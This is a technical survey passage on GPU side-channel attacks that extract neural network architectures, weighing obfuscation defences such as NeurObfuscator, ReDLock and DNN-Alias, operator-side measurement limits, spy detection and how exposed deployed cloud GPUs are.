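One way to change the work is to duplicate a channel. Suppose that a channel has the value 6 at some position and that the next layer multiplies it by a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 3 to an output. The owner copies the filter that produces the channel and halves the outgoing weights. Two channels now have the value 6, and each contributes 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which again adds up to 3. For any value x and weight w:

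x·w = x·(w/2) + x·(w/2)

The output stays the same, but the GPU does more work. Take the 3×3 layer from the earlier example, with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and a 56 by 56 output, and duplicate 16 of its input channels:

| | Original | With 16 duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Input channels | 64 | 80 |
| Multiply-adds | 231,211,008 | 289,013,760 |
| Weights | 73,728 | 92,160 |
| Activations read | 200,704 | 250,880 |

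An attacker with perfect measurements would correctly conclude that the layer has 80 input channels, but could not tell from these totals that 16 of them are copies.

Another way is to insert an identity layer, which passes on its input unchanged. Suppose that three channels have the values 5, −2 and 3, which a ReLU layer turns into 5, 0 and 3. An identity layer with 1×1 filters then computes:

- 1·5 + 0·0 + 0·3 = 5
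- 0·5 + 1·0 + 0·3 = 0
- 0·5 + 0·0 + 1·3 = 3

A second ReLU doesn't change these values, because none of them is negative. The network now has two convolutions and two ReLU layers instead of one of each.

Identity filters can also be wider. For an odd filter width k, the weight in row a and column b that connects input channel d to output channel m is

U(a, b, d, m) = 1 if a = b = (k + 1)/2 and d = m, and 0 otherwise

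Rows and columns are numbered from 1, so each 3×3 filter has a single 1, in the centre of the grid for its own channel. Wide identity filters take a lot of computation. After the layer in the table, a 1×1 identity layer would need 51 million multiply-adds, and a 3×3 one would need 462 million, twice as many as the original layer.

The identity layer works with ReLU because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once. Swish, an activation function that divides x by t = 1 + e^(−x), doesn't have this property. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022), in *ObfuNAS*, therefore use a "fake swish" that computes x·t/t, which equals x. They expect an attacker who times it to mistake it for real swish because the two use similar operations.

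### The eight changes in NeurObfuscator

Li and colleagues built eight changes into a tool, NeurObfuscator. They describe it as the first software-only defence against architecture theft, although *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already proposed changing a machine-learning framework to confuse cache attacks.

| Change | What the tool does | What it alters in the trace |
|---|---|---|
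| Layer widening | Duplicates output channels | Memory traffic and arithmetic of this layer and the next |
| Filter widening | Surrounds each filter with zeros, for example turning 1×1 into 3×3 | Duration and memory traffic of the convolution |
| Dummy addition | Adds zeros to a layer's output | Cache accesses, if the compiler fuses the addition into the layer's kernel |
| Changed schedule | Divides the same calculation into blocks of a different shape | Duration, memory traffic and cache use |
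| Layer branching | Splits a layer into two or four smaller ones and joins the results | Number of kernels, and the data each one handles |
| Layer deepening | Inserts an identity layer | Number of kernels |
| Layer skipping | Computes an extra layer whose weights are all zero and adds its output | Number of kernels |
| Selective fusion | Limits how many operations the compiler may combine | Number of kernels, and the duration and memory traffic of each |

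Widening, dummy addition and changed schedules mainly distort the sizes that an attacker infers. Branching, deepening, skipping and selective fusion distort the layer sequence.

Branching can divide either the outputs or the inputs. If the tool divides the outputs in two, each branch reads the whole input but uses half of the weights and writes half of the output. If it divides the inputs, each branch reads half of the input, and the GPU adds the two results.

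Changing the schedule doesn't change a network's layers. The TVM compiler splits each convolution into nested blocks, such as 4 × 8 × 4, and the tool replaces this with 1 × 8 × 16, which covers the same 128 values in a different order. Not every replacement is practical, as one of the three that Li and colleagues profiled greatly increased running time and memory reads. *NNReArch* (2022) uses the same idea against attacks that measure electromagnetic emissions from an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip.

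Li and colleagues found that ordinary compiler tuning did not create enough variation, because TVM produced the same schedule whether it tried 200, 400 or 800 options. But Mindgard's *Compilation as defense* reports that tuning reduced the fidelity of DeepSniffer's reconstructions by up to about 43%.

### Searching within a latency budget

Applying every change to every layer would make the network far too slow. On single convolutions, Li and colleagues found that splitting a layer in two increased running time by 21% to 27%, adding an identity layer by 39% to 89%, and adding a layer of zeros by 70% to 130%. Preventing fusion increased it the least, by about 15%.

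They therefore used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates through selection, recombination and random variation. The owner sets a latency budget B, such as 0.02 for 2% more time per inference. The search has five steps:

1. Create 16 versions of the network with randomly chosen changes.
2. Run each version on the GPU, record its trace with NVIDIA's profiler, and use LSTM predictors to reconstruct its layers.
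3. Score each version by the predictors' errors and its running time.
4. Keep the better half, combine their lists of changes into new versions, and vary these at random.
5. Repeat until the scores stop improving, which took about 20 rounds.

If T is the running time of the rewritten network and T₀ that of the original, the score is

score = average layer error rate / (ε + ((T − (1 + B)·T₀) / T₀)²)

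where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With B = 0.02 and, for illustration, ε = 0.001, a version with an error rate of 2 that uses exactly the budget scores 2,000. A version with an error rate of 3 that runs 12% slower than the original scores only 273. The formula also penalises networks that are faster than the budget allows. A version with an error rate of 2 and no slowdown at all would score 1,429.

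### What the predictors got wrong

Li and colleagues tested their tool against LSTM predictors given the three levels of information described earlier, ranging from kernel durations alone to durations, memory traffic and cache counters. On a GTX 1660, they rewrote small-image versions of VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 and averaged the errors of 15 predictors, five for each level. On an RTX 3090, they rewrote larger-image versions of VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2. They used only three predictors there, all with full information, because predictors with less information had trouble even with the original networks.

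In the best-known result, ResNet-18 had a layer error rate of 2.44 (44 edits divided by 18 layers) with 2% more latency. Turning one layer sequence into another takes at most as many edits as the longer one has layers, so the predicted network must have had at least about 44 layers. The error rate alone doesn't show whether the prediction lacked the true layers or contained them among extra ones. If it contained them, an attacker who learned which layers to delete could recover the original.

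To test the protection of layer sizes, Li and colleagues rewrote a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels. The predictor put the numbers at 207 and 93. This cost 2% more latency for that layer, not for the whole network. The sum of the relative errors is

|207 − 64| / 64 + |93 − 128| / 128 = 2.23 + 0.27 = 2.51

Nearly all the error is in the number of input channels (the two terms are rounded). With a budget of 20%, the predictor gave 141 and 413, a total error of 3.43.

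Rewriting a layer can also increase a predictor's error by more than the real change in the layer's size. When Li and colleagues' only change was to widen the previous layer by 25%, the error was 1.20. A correct prediction for the rewritten layer would have been 80 input channels instead of the original 64, an error of 0.25. The rest came from the predictor's mistakes on an unfamiliar trace, which more suitable training data might correct.

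### An attacker who has the tool

Li and colleagues trained their predictors only on unmodified networks, so they tested an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Kerckhoffs's principle, a standard one in security, is to assume that the attacker knows the method and lacks only the secret key. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) applies this principle to a defence against power measurements and concludes that a fixed change with a public rule is obfuscation rather than a robust defence. In one case, retraining on protected data raised the attacker's accuracy from 45.5% to 56.5%.

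In *NeuroUnlock*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) assumed the attacker has a copy of NeurObfuscator, whose code is public. They used it to rewrite random networks and trained a translation program on pairs of rewritten and original layer sequences. The program treats a network as a sentence and each layer as a word. In the attack, an LSTM predicts a layer sequence from the victim's trace, and the translation program turns that sequence into a guess at the original.

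The group also proposed a defence, ReDLock, which decides at random whether to branch, deepen or skip at each layer, with a probability of 50% for each change. It creates 20 versions of a network and keeps the one that a predictor reads worst. These are the results on an RTX 2080 Ti:

| | NeurObfuscator | ReDLock |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random networks, layer error rate before translation | 0.62 | 0.74 |
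| The same, after translation | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Four standard networks, before translation | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| The same, after translation | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Running time compared with the original | 1.37 times | 2 times |

The translation removed about two thirds of the error that NeurObfuscator had caused on random networks and half of it on VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. Even before translation, the error rates were far below the 2.44 for ResNet-18, although rewriting made these networks 37% slower, compared with 2% for ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 result is therefore a poor guide to how well the tool protects other networks.

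Random changes were harder to reverse, but they doubled the running time. Ahmadi and colleagues consider this slowdown acceptable, though a busy service would have to rent about twice as many GPUs.

The attack assumed that the layer sizes were known exactly, so it tested only whether the sequence could be recovered. It also used the first predictor unchanged, as trained on unmodified networks. An attacker could retrain that predictor on traces of rewritten networks as well.

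### Making the layers look alike

A follow-up, *DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023), tries to make the layers resemble each other instead of choosing changes by how badly they fool a particular predictor. Its search reduces the standard deviation of the kernels' durations, memory reads and memory writes. For example, splitting a large convolution into several small ones makes it look more like a fully connected layer. For ResNet-20, the standard deviation of the durations fell by 32%.

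The average layer error rate on the four standard networks rose from 0.05 to 1.8. After an attack with NeuroUnlock, it was still about 1 (the paper gives both 0.9 and 1.1), compared with 0.31 for NeurObfuscator. Memory reads took 13% longer and writes 40% longer, while computing time fell by 25%.

This protection may be weaker than it looks, because the rewritten networks differed from the originals by a layer error rate of only 0.1. An attacker who recovered a rewritten network's architecture perfectly would be very close to the original. Most of the 1.8 must therefore come from using a predictor that had never seen such traces. Retraining that predictor on networks rewritten with DNN-Alias would be the most important test of the method, but Ahmadi and colleagues don't report doing so.

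*NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) makes a more general criticism of fixed changes. If a layer causes traffic X and the defence adds N, the attacker measures X + N. Repeating the measurement removes random variation, and someone inside the company could leak the constant that remains, which the attacker can subtract to find X. The paper reports breaking several defences this way, including NeurObfuscator and ObfuNAS, with at most 60,000 runs. However, its attacker watches the memory bus of a specialised chip, and NeurObfuscator chooses its changes separately for each network, so no single leaked constant would undo its changes to every network.

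Their own defence compresses the data as well as padding it, so the attacker measures C·X + N, where the factor C varies. It requires a redesigned chip, which a customer renting a GPU can't provide.

### Does the wrong architecture still help an attacker?

An attacker may not care whether the architecture is the original. According to the research blog Computer Architecture Today, copying a large network exactly is infeasible in practice, and attackers have more realistic goals, such as a model that works about as well.

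Zhou and colleagues therefore assumed that the attacker reads the rewritten architecture perfectly and then trains it from scratch. During this training, the extra layers don't have to remain identity layers or zeros and can learn something useful. In one example, the defence turned a victim network with 77.2% accuracy into an architecture that could reach 93.02%, which would have given the attacker a better design than the owner's.

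ObfuNAS instead searches for the rewritten network that reaches the lowest accuracy when someone else trains it, within a limit on arithmetic. Besides widening and deepening, it replaces average pooling or shortcuts with convolutions, and it adds shortcuts whose values the network multiplies by zero. These are some of the accuracies after retraining:

| Victim | Original | ObfuNAS | NeurObfuscator's changes |
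|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, first network | 84.61% | 82.65% | 87.11% |
| NAS-Bench-101, second network | 89.63% | 87.02% | 91.73% |
| NAS-Bench-301, first network | 92.86% | 91.74% | 92.87% |
| AlphaNet, smallest network | 77.78% | 77.41% | 77.96% |
| AlphaNet, largest network | 80.82% | 80.85% | 81.23% |

NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-301 are public collections of small image networks with known or predicted accuracies, and AlphaNet is a family of networks for ImageNet. The comparison is unfavourable to NeurObfuscator because the search had no latency limit. NeurObfuscator's versions of the first two networks need more than four times as much arithmetic as the originals, which is more than an owner would accept to hide an architecture.

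Zhou and colleagues argue that even one percentage point of accuracy matters to people searching for the best possible architectures. But an attacker who wants a useful substitute would lose at most 2.6 points, and almost nothing on the ImageNet networks.

The *NeuroUnlock* experiments suggest the opposite. A VGG-11 rewritten with NeurObfuscator stayed near 10% accuracy in training, no better than guessing among ten classes. The training setup may be partly responsible, because the group trained every network for only 30 epochs and even the original VGG-11 reached just 70%, which is low for that network on these images. An attacker whose substitute learned nothing would probably try other training settings.

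This also affects the tests with adversarial examples. These are Ahmadi and colleagues' success rates against VGG-11:

| Substitute | Rewritten architecture | Architecture recovered by NeuroUnlock |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 with NeurObfuscator | 0.3% | 75% |
| VGG-11 with ReDLock | 0.3% | 40% |
| VGG-11 with DNN-Alias | 0.2% | 51% |

With the original architecture, the success rate was 98%. The rates near zero are weak evidence of protection, because a substitute that has learned nothing is useless for this attack, whatever the victim's architecture.

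An attacker could also have ignored the side channel and used a standard network as the substitute. The success rate was 14% with GoogLeNet, 48% with Inception-V3 and 88% with ResNet-34, which did better than any of the recovered architectures. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture and so can't choose a similar family, but an attacker who can query the victim can try several substitutes and keep the one that works. Hiding the architecture therefore did little to prevent adversarial attacks in this experiment. It may matter more in others, since Hu and colleagues had far less success against ResNet-18 with standard networks than with an extracted architecture.

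Hiding a network's architecture can help protect its weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) notes that almost all existing mathematical attacks that recover weights from a network's answers need to know the architecture. The paper warns that hiding it would no longer be a promising protection if such attacks could work without that knowledge. Researchers had already shown in 2023 that they can for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer.

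### Later methods and what they protect

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) rates architecture obfuscation as "particularly effective for protecting proprietary model designs" and lists overhead as its main drawback. Whether obfuscation is effective against a side channel depends on what the method changes.

Some methods change only the stored model. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) renames operations, replaces the recorded layer sizes with random ones and adds dummy nodes and connections to the model's graph. This can confuse someone who opens the file, but it hides nothing from a spy sharing the GPU unless the GPU executes the dummy parts. According to *DynaMO* (2024), someone with the file can follow the real data through the network to undo structural changes that don't affect the computation.

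Other methods protect the weights on a GPU that the model's owner doesn't trust. *Phantom*, by Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, adds small convolution layers that make the model perform badly for a thief. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor, holds the keys that select the correct results. *MirageNet* (2026) divides the work in a similar way and mixes altered filters with decoys. Both methods add work on the GPU and so change its trace, but they are meant to make a stolen model useless, not to mislead someone who measures the trace.

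Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* that adding redundant parts to a network barely changes its outputs, so adversarial examples for one version tend to work on the others. Their method, VeilNN, gives each device a version with different layers and slightly different weights. It reduced the success of attacks transferred from one device to another by 49% on average. The attacker in their scenario unpacks the model from an app, so the result doesn't show how well VeilNN would disguise a GPU trace.

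Different versions could also help against side channels, because an attacker who has learned to read one version would have to start again with the next. *ObfusBFA* (2025), which inserts random dummy layers to protect networks from deliberate memory errors, similarly argues that an attacker using timing would have no timing profile of the original network and too many possible random changes to work through. The point about the missing profile fails if the original is a published model, because anyone can download and time it.

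### Recognising a rewritten model from a list

The studies of NeurObfuscator, ReDLock, ObfuNAS and DNN-Alias didn't test model identification, the task at which spies on a shared GPU have done best.

A rewritten network does the same work on every run, so its trace is as repeatable as the original's. If a company sends the same version to all its customers, an attacker who has one copy can record its trace and add it to the list of candidates. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues often needed only one profile per candidate. If the owner keeps the version private, the attacker would have to create many versions of each candidate with the same rewriting tool and train on all of them.

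NeuroUnlock's results suggest how well that might work. An error rate of 0.31 is about five edits in a 15-layer network. VGG-11 and VGG-13 differ by only two convolutions, so the attacker could easily confuse them, but would be much less likely to mistake either for ResNet-32.

The effect also depends on what the spy measures. Gu and colleagues' spy detects kernel launches, so splitting layers or preventing fusion would change its readings directly. Kim and colleagues' spy can't detect what happens within a full turn, so splitting a convolution might change its readings very little. With a latency budget of 2%, the repeating patterns would also become only slightly longer. Their classifier might therefore still recognise the network.

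The obfuscation experiments recorded traces of inference, but Kim and colleagues also attacked training, as Wei and colleagues had done in Leaky DNN. An owner who rewrites a network after training it has already exposed the original to any spy present during training. To avoid this, the owner would have to train the rewritten network from the start. Ahmadi and colleagues did so with a VGG-11 rewritten by DNN-Alias and found no loss of accuracy, but any slowdown from the rewriting would apply to every training step.

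## Limiting what a neighbouring process can measure

An operator can also make the spy's measurements less informative without changing the victim's network. Unlike rewriting a network, this protects every program on the GPU, but the operator or NVIDIA has to do it. One such defence is to reserve the performance counters for administrators. In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested two milder limits. The defences that Kim and colleagues propose against time-slice measurement are all untested.

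### Limits on the memory interface

The 2018 tests concerned the interface that reports how much GPU memory is free. A browser allocates GPU memory for the objects on a page, so free memory changes in a different pattern for each website. The spy checked it every 60 microseconds and distinguished 200 websites with 90.4% accuracy.

A rate limit restricts how often a program may check memory use, so the spy misses any allocation that is made and freed between two checks. Rounding the reported figure hides small changes. Most of the browser's allocations were 128 kilobytes, so with rounding to 8 megabytes, it takes 64 of them to move the figure by one step.

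Naghibijouybari and colleagues recorded 50 websites under these limits and retrained the classifier each time, so the attacker was prepared for the defence:

| Limit | Precision |
|---|---|
| Rate limit alone, at its strictest | About 40% |
| Rounding to 8 megabytes | About 7% |
| Rounding to 4 megabytes plus a rate limit | About 4% |

Guessing would be right 2% of the time. Rounding was much more effective than even the strictest rate limit, which allowed two checks a second.

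The group also had two cooperating programs send messages by allocating memory and checking how much was free. Without a limit on checks, they sent about 4,000 bits per second. With limits of 1,000, 100 and 2 checks per second, the rate fell to 910, 98 and 2 bits per second. The strictest limit made communication about 2,000 times slower but still left website identification at 40%. Choosing one of 50 websites or one of 20 neural networks takes less than six bits of information, so a few good readings can be enough.

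Naghibijouybari and colleagues expected similar results for their other attacks, but they did not test these limits on performance counters or on the neural network attack. Rounding might work less well against the neural network attack, because networks use much more memory than web pages. For example, the three convolutions that VGG-19 adds to VGG-16 have about 5.3 million weights. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these weights take up 21 megabytes, which is more than two rounding steps of 8 megabytes.

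Neither limit uses GPU time. A program checking whether its data will fit in memory can usually tolerate an error of a few megabytes, but a developer tuning a kernel may need exact counter readings. A spy could evade a rate limit on each program by spreading its checks over several programs, so the limit would have to apply to each user's programs combined.

### Coarser event timing

Kim and colleagues' spy measures time with CUDA events, in steps of 0.5 microseconds. The researchers suggest restricting access to these events or making the steps larger, so that short and long turns give the same reading. The GPU would lose no processing time.

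However, the steps would have to be very large. The spy's readings range from about 2.7 milliseconds for the shortest turns to 4.7 for a full one, so steps of 0.1 milliseconds would still separate about 20 lengths. Even with steps of 2 milliseconds, 4,000 times coarser than now, the shortest turns would read as 2 milliseconds and the longest as 4. Developers often need to time kernels that last only microseconds, and they would have to run each one thousands of times and divide the total.

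The spy could also use another clock. Kim and colleagues warn that new timing methods might get around the restriction, because the scheduler's behaviour would not change. According to Naghibijouybari and colleagues, most web browsers had reduced the precision of their timers by 2018, which stopped several earlier attacks. Later browser attacks on GPUs used a counting thread as a clock. A counting thread would not help this spy, but the CPU's clock would, because it keeps running during the victim's turn.

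*NVBleed* proposes a coarser clock and restricted counters against leaks through NVLink, where the same question about other clocks arises.

### Changing the slice limit

At the usual limit of about 2 milliseconds, the spy's 2.5-millisecond kernel encloses exactly one of the victim's turns. With a different limit, it might enclose none or several. Kim and colleagues point to NVIDIA's DRIVE OS, software for computers in cars, which allows different limits for different priorities. NVIDIA's *Tegra GPU Scheduling Improvements* recommends at most 1.5 milliseconds for low priority, 2 for medium and 11.6 for a single high-priority program. A privileged program can set another program's limit and prevent that program from changing it back.

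Some changes would not stop the spy. This table applies the earlier formula for enclosed turns to several limits. The last column assumes that every turn is full and each switch takes 0.2 milliseconds, as on the A100.

| Slice limit | Victim's turns enclosed by a 2.5 ms kernel | GPU time spent on switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 ms | 2 | 17% |
| 1.5 ms | 1 | 12% |
| 2.0 ms | 1 | 9% |
| 11.6 ms | 0 | 2% |

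Lowering the spy's priority from medium to low would still leave it with one enclosed turn. If the victim's limit also fell to 1.5 milliseconds, the victim's full turns would be shorter and the attacker's classifier would no longer match them. A long slice stops this particular kernel and wastes less time on switching, but it makes other programs wait longer.

Kubernetes' *Time-slicing* describes a setting for ordinary servers that offers short, medium and long time slices. The setting is an early test feature and is off by default.

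If an operator changes the limit, a spy can measure the new one. Kim and colleagues' first series of measurements alongside another program took only about nine seconds in total, so the operator would have to change the limit more than once in that time.

The scheduler could instead choose a random limit for every turn, so that the spy would not know how many turns a reading covered. There appears to be no published test of this on a GPU from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which running an unexpected number of background programs reduced the average F1 score to 67.67%. An attacker could prepare for random limits by training on recordings made under them. Random limits also wouldn't hide a turn that ends early. If the victim runs out of work after 0.5 milliseconds, its turn lasts 0.5 milliseconds under any of the limits in the table.

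### Equal slices for every program

If every time slice had the same length, whether or not the program had work to do, the spy would always get the same reading. Kim and colleagues suggest doing this in Kubernetes by giving each application the same number of replicas. They write that each replica corresponds to a slice of fixed length.

Giving programs equal numbers of GPU replicas probably wouldn't stop the spy. According to NVIDIA's documentation, replicas only give applications access to a shared GPU, which divides its time equally among all processes. An application can start any number of processes, and one with two replicas doesn't get twice the time. NVIDIA also doesn't promise a fixed slice length, so a program that runs out of work would presumably still end its turn early.

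In NVIDIA's software for virtual machines, the default scheduler moves on when a machine has no work, while the equal-share scheduler leaves the GPU idle for the rest of that machine's slice, according to *vGPU Features*. *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs* includes a sample log from three virtual machines under equal share, in which the seven slices last between 2.078 and 2.086 milliseconds.

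Even these slices vary in length. If a machine's work runs past the end of its slice, the scheduler shortens its later slices to compensate. The spy's clock can in principle measure differences of a few microseconds, but it is unknown whether these differences reveal anything useful about a network. The log also doesn't record how busy the machines were, so it is weak evidence that an idle machine's slices look the same as a busy one's.

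Equal shares leave the GPU idle when a virtual machine doesn't need all of its share. Suppose that one of three virtual machines always has work and the other two each need the GPU for 20% of the time. Under the default scheduler, the busy machine can use the remaining 60%, so the GPU is never idle. With equal shares, the busy machine gets only a third of the time, and the GPU is idle for about 27% of it.

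Equal time slices also hide only the length of each turn on the GPU. A spy could still use Prime+Probe on a cache or TLB. The scheduler divides time between virtual machines, so it doesn't separate two programs inside the same virtual machine.

### Separate partitions

Programs in different MIG instances don't take turns with each other, so Kim and colleagues' spy would have nothing to measure. The researchers add that the operator must keep the spy out of the victim's instance. NVIDIA replied to them that such leaks are hard to eliminate without a significant loss of performance, and recommended MIG or confidential computing for very sensitive work.

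Partitions waste capacity when demand is uneven. A training job in the smallest instance of an A100 has a seventh of the SMs even if the other instances are empty. MIG also isn't available on the GeForce cards that Kim and colleagues attacked.

A spy could switch to something the instances still share, as Nazaraliyev and colleagues did with the driver. Putting several virtual machines in one instance brings back the original problem, but the operator can choose a separate scheduling policy for each instance, including equal shares.

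Programs on separate GPUs can also leak information through shared CPU memory. Song and colleagues, who found this channel, propose making programs use the same number of memory pages regardless of the secret, or assigning customers to different memory controllers. Like the 2018 study, theirs tested an attacker that had retrained under the defence. They have not fully measured how much the defences slow programs or increase energy use.

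### Detecting the spy

All these measures have drawbacks even when nobody is spying. An operator could limit the drawbacks by turning the measures on only after detecting a spy. The cloud provider would usually have to do the detecting, because customers can't see their neighbours' processes or the host's hardware counters.

Existing detectors look for unusual hardware activity, such as the frequent cache misses caused by a Prime+Probe spy. *GPUGuard* (2019), by Xu, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, used a decision tree to detect competition for hardware between programs running at the same time. It detected every case, with a false-positive rate of 8.5%. After an alarm, a second mechanism separates the programs' use of the hardware, which reduces performance by 8% to 23%.

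False alarms matter because spies are presumably rare. If one program in 1,000 is a spy, a detector with these rates would correctly report the spy and wrongly report about 85 other programs. If every false alarm triggered the protection, harmless programs would lose about 0.7% to 2% of their performance on average. Making the programs take turns all the time would slow them much more (*GPUGuard* was 69% to 96% faster), and it would also give Kim and colleagues' spy the turns it needs.

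A detector of this type would probably overlook the spy, because its empty loop causes almost no cache misses, fewer than an ordinary training program. Lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't help, because a threshold low enough to catch the spy would also flag nearly every other program.

Kim and colleagues therefore suggest detecting a spy by its pattern of kernel launches. Their spy repeatedly launches the same kernel, which uses very little of the GPU and always runs for the same length of time. Training a neural network also produces a repeating pattern, but its kernels vary in length and use far more threads. The driver could probably record launches and durations using little GPU time. Some harmless programs, such as speed tests, would look similar to a spy. A spy could also vary its kernels or mix in ordinary work, though this would make its readings noisier. Nobody seems to have built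 such a detector, so its error rates are unknown.

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that records the counter readings of a program's kernels under safe conditions and later checks whether new runs match. Tests on a V100 and an RTX 4060 covered memory overflows, altered kernel code, Rowhammer (which flips bits in memory) and deliberate slowdowns. Under controlled conditions, the monitor detected up to 100% of the attacks, with false-positive rates as low as 0%.

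None of the four attacks used a spy process. *ShadowScope* checks whether the victim's kernels behave as expected, and a spy that only measures turns on the GPU doesn't change what those kernels compute. The monitor also can't observe the spy directly, because CUPTI only profiles kernels in the profiler's own context. It may detect that the victim is running slowly, but a busy, harmless neighbour would have the same effect.

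Almusaddar and colleagues also say that GPU counters are poorly suited to detection because the readings come too slowly for short kernels, profiling slows the program down, and some counters can't run together. Their proposed hardware version would avoid these problems with an average slowdown of 4.6%, but it needs a modified GPU.

Monitoring could even help a spy. Enabling the counters for the monitor may also give other users access to them. *ShadowScope* adds a small marker kernel before and after each kernel it checks, and the markers can encode the kernel's configuration and input size. In the paper's example, the markers divide a recording of AlexNet into its layers. A neighbour that detected them would learn where each layer begins and ends, which is one of the hardest things to infer from ordinary measurements. The paper doesn't test whether a neighbour could detect them.

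## How much these attacks reveal in deployed systems

Nearly all of these attacks require a spy process running on the victim's GPU, so the risk in deployed systems depends on how often strangers share one. Cloud providers at first rented out only whole GPUs, according to Jin and colleagues. Several now also sell virtual machines with a fraction of a GPU, where such sharing is most likely.

### Fractions of a GPU for rent

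Microsoft introduced virtual machines with a fraction of a GPU in 2019, according to its *Choose the right size for your workload*, and customers can rent as little as a sixth of an A10. AWS followed in July 2025 with G6f instances, which offer an eighth, a quarter or half of an L4 (*Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs*, 2025). Google began a preview of halves, quarters and eighths of its RTX PRO 6000 GPUs in March 2026 (Lohmeyer, *Google Cloud and NVIDIA expand AI innovation across industries at GTC 2026*, 2026), and DEV Community reports that these became generally available later that year. Jin and colleagues also name Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr as providers.

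AWS and Google don't say in their announcements who gets the rest of a divided GPU. It probably goes to other customers, because a provider that left it empty would lose the savings it advertises. The announcements also don't include the number of GPUs divided, so it is unclear how common this kind of sharing is.

Providers market the smallest fractions mainly for remote desktops, design software and streaming. The memory also limits which networks fit. With 16-bit numbers, each weight takes up two bytes:

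| Fraction | Memory | Most weights that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 of an L4 (AWS) | 3 GB | 1.5 billion |
| 1/6 of an A10 (Microsoft) | 4 GB | 2 billion |
| 1/2 of an L4 (AWS) | 12 GB | 6 billion |
| 1/2 of an RTX PRO 6000 (Google) | 48 GB | 24 billion |

The real limits are lower, because activations need memory too. Storing each weight in 4 bits would allow four times as many weights. Google recommends its half GPUs for running language models, among other uses. Microsoft advertises a series that starts at a sixth of an AMD GPU, partly for small and medium language models. Image classifiers like those in Kim and colleagues' list would fit into any of these fractions.

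### Sharing within one organisation

Most other GPU sharing takes place inside one organisation. According to NVIDIA, a program in Kubernetes typically has exclusive access to a GPU, and an administrator has to turn on time-slicing. In Google's Kubernetes service, customers can attach only whole GPUs to their machines before dividing them with MIG, so the programs in a GPU's partitions all belong to the same customer.

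Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* suggests time-slicing when, for example, several users are testing prototypes, and MPS when cooperating processes act as a single application. Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* describes similar sharing among users of its AI platform. Cloud providers also put several of their own services on one GPU. *SGDRC* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that they often combine a service that has to answer quickly with a less urgent one that uses the spare capacity.

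In all these cases, the spy would have to be an insider or an intruder who has taken over one of the programs. An insider can often look up the network's design in the company's files, but an intruder confined to one container could learn something new from the side channel.

The distinction doesn't hold when a company runs its customers' code in its own cluster. Google Cloud's *Running multi-instance GPUs* advises against using MIG partitions for untrusted workloads, although NVIDIA recommended MIG to Kim and colleagues as a way to isolate such workloads. Google doesn't give a reason, but it may be less concerned about GPU side channels than about containers on one machine sharing an operating system, which gives one program a much more direct way to attack another.

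University clusters fall between these cases, since their users may belong to competing research groups. Slurm, the scheduling software on many of them, gives each job whole GPUs unless an administrator has set up sharing. Where GPUs are shared, a spy could learn about a colleague's unpublished network, but researchers usually publish their designs eventually.

Programs on a personal computer constantly take turns on the GPU. A malicious program running under the owner's account usually doesn't need a side channel, because it can read the model file. The attack makes more sense when the spy has a separate account or runs in a sandbox that still allows native GPU code. Virtual desktop users can also share a machine. Microsoft says up to 25 people can use applications on one of its A10 machines at once, though they would normally work for the same customer.

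### Where large language models run

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, let alone a fraction of one. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, so it takes at least two 80-gigabyte H100s. A model with a trillion weights needs at least 13 of them, even with 8-bit numbers. For very large mixture-of-experts models, Google recommends machines built around NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs in one rack. Salesforce uses the same hardware for training.

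Thousands of people may use such a model at once, but they only send text to the operator's program, which processes many requests together. They can't run their own programs on the operator's GPUs, so they can't start a spy process there.

Customers who rent whole GPUs may still share a machine with other customers. Google Cloud rents out groups of two, four or eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, and says it isolates the PCIe paths of different customers on the same machine for groups smaller than eight. Leaks between separate GPUs remain possible, but the one Song and colleagues found revealed the length of a language model's answers, not the model's architecture.

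A spy therefore has the least access to the models with the most valuable designs. A closed developer's main model probably runs on GPUs reserved for it, while a language model on a rented fraction of a GPU is small and likely to be based on a published model.

### What a spy needs in practice

The spy first has to reach the victim's GPU while the victim is running, a step the published attacks skip. Suppose a provider has 1,000 A10s, divides each into six and places new virtual machines at random. An attacker with virtual machines on 20 different A10s then has a 2% chance of sharing a GPU with one particular victim. Real providers don't place machines at random, and the attacker could keep trying, so the true chance could be much higher or lower.

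The attacker then has to recognise the right neighbour. Those 20 GPUs have room for 100 other virtual machines. The spy's readings don't show who owns them, and identifying a network is of little use if the attacker doesn't know whose it is. Suppose all 100 machines are busy, but only 10 are training a network on the attacker's list. A classifier with Kim and colleagues' average recall would identify about nine of those 10 correctly, but it would also pick a network from its list for each of the other 90. Only about 9% of its predictions would be right, compared with more than 94% in the laboratory. An attacker could reduce the false predictions by first checking whether a neighbour's activity resembles training.

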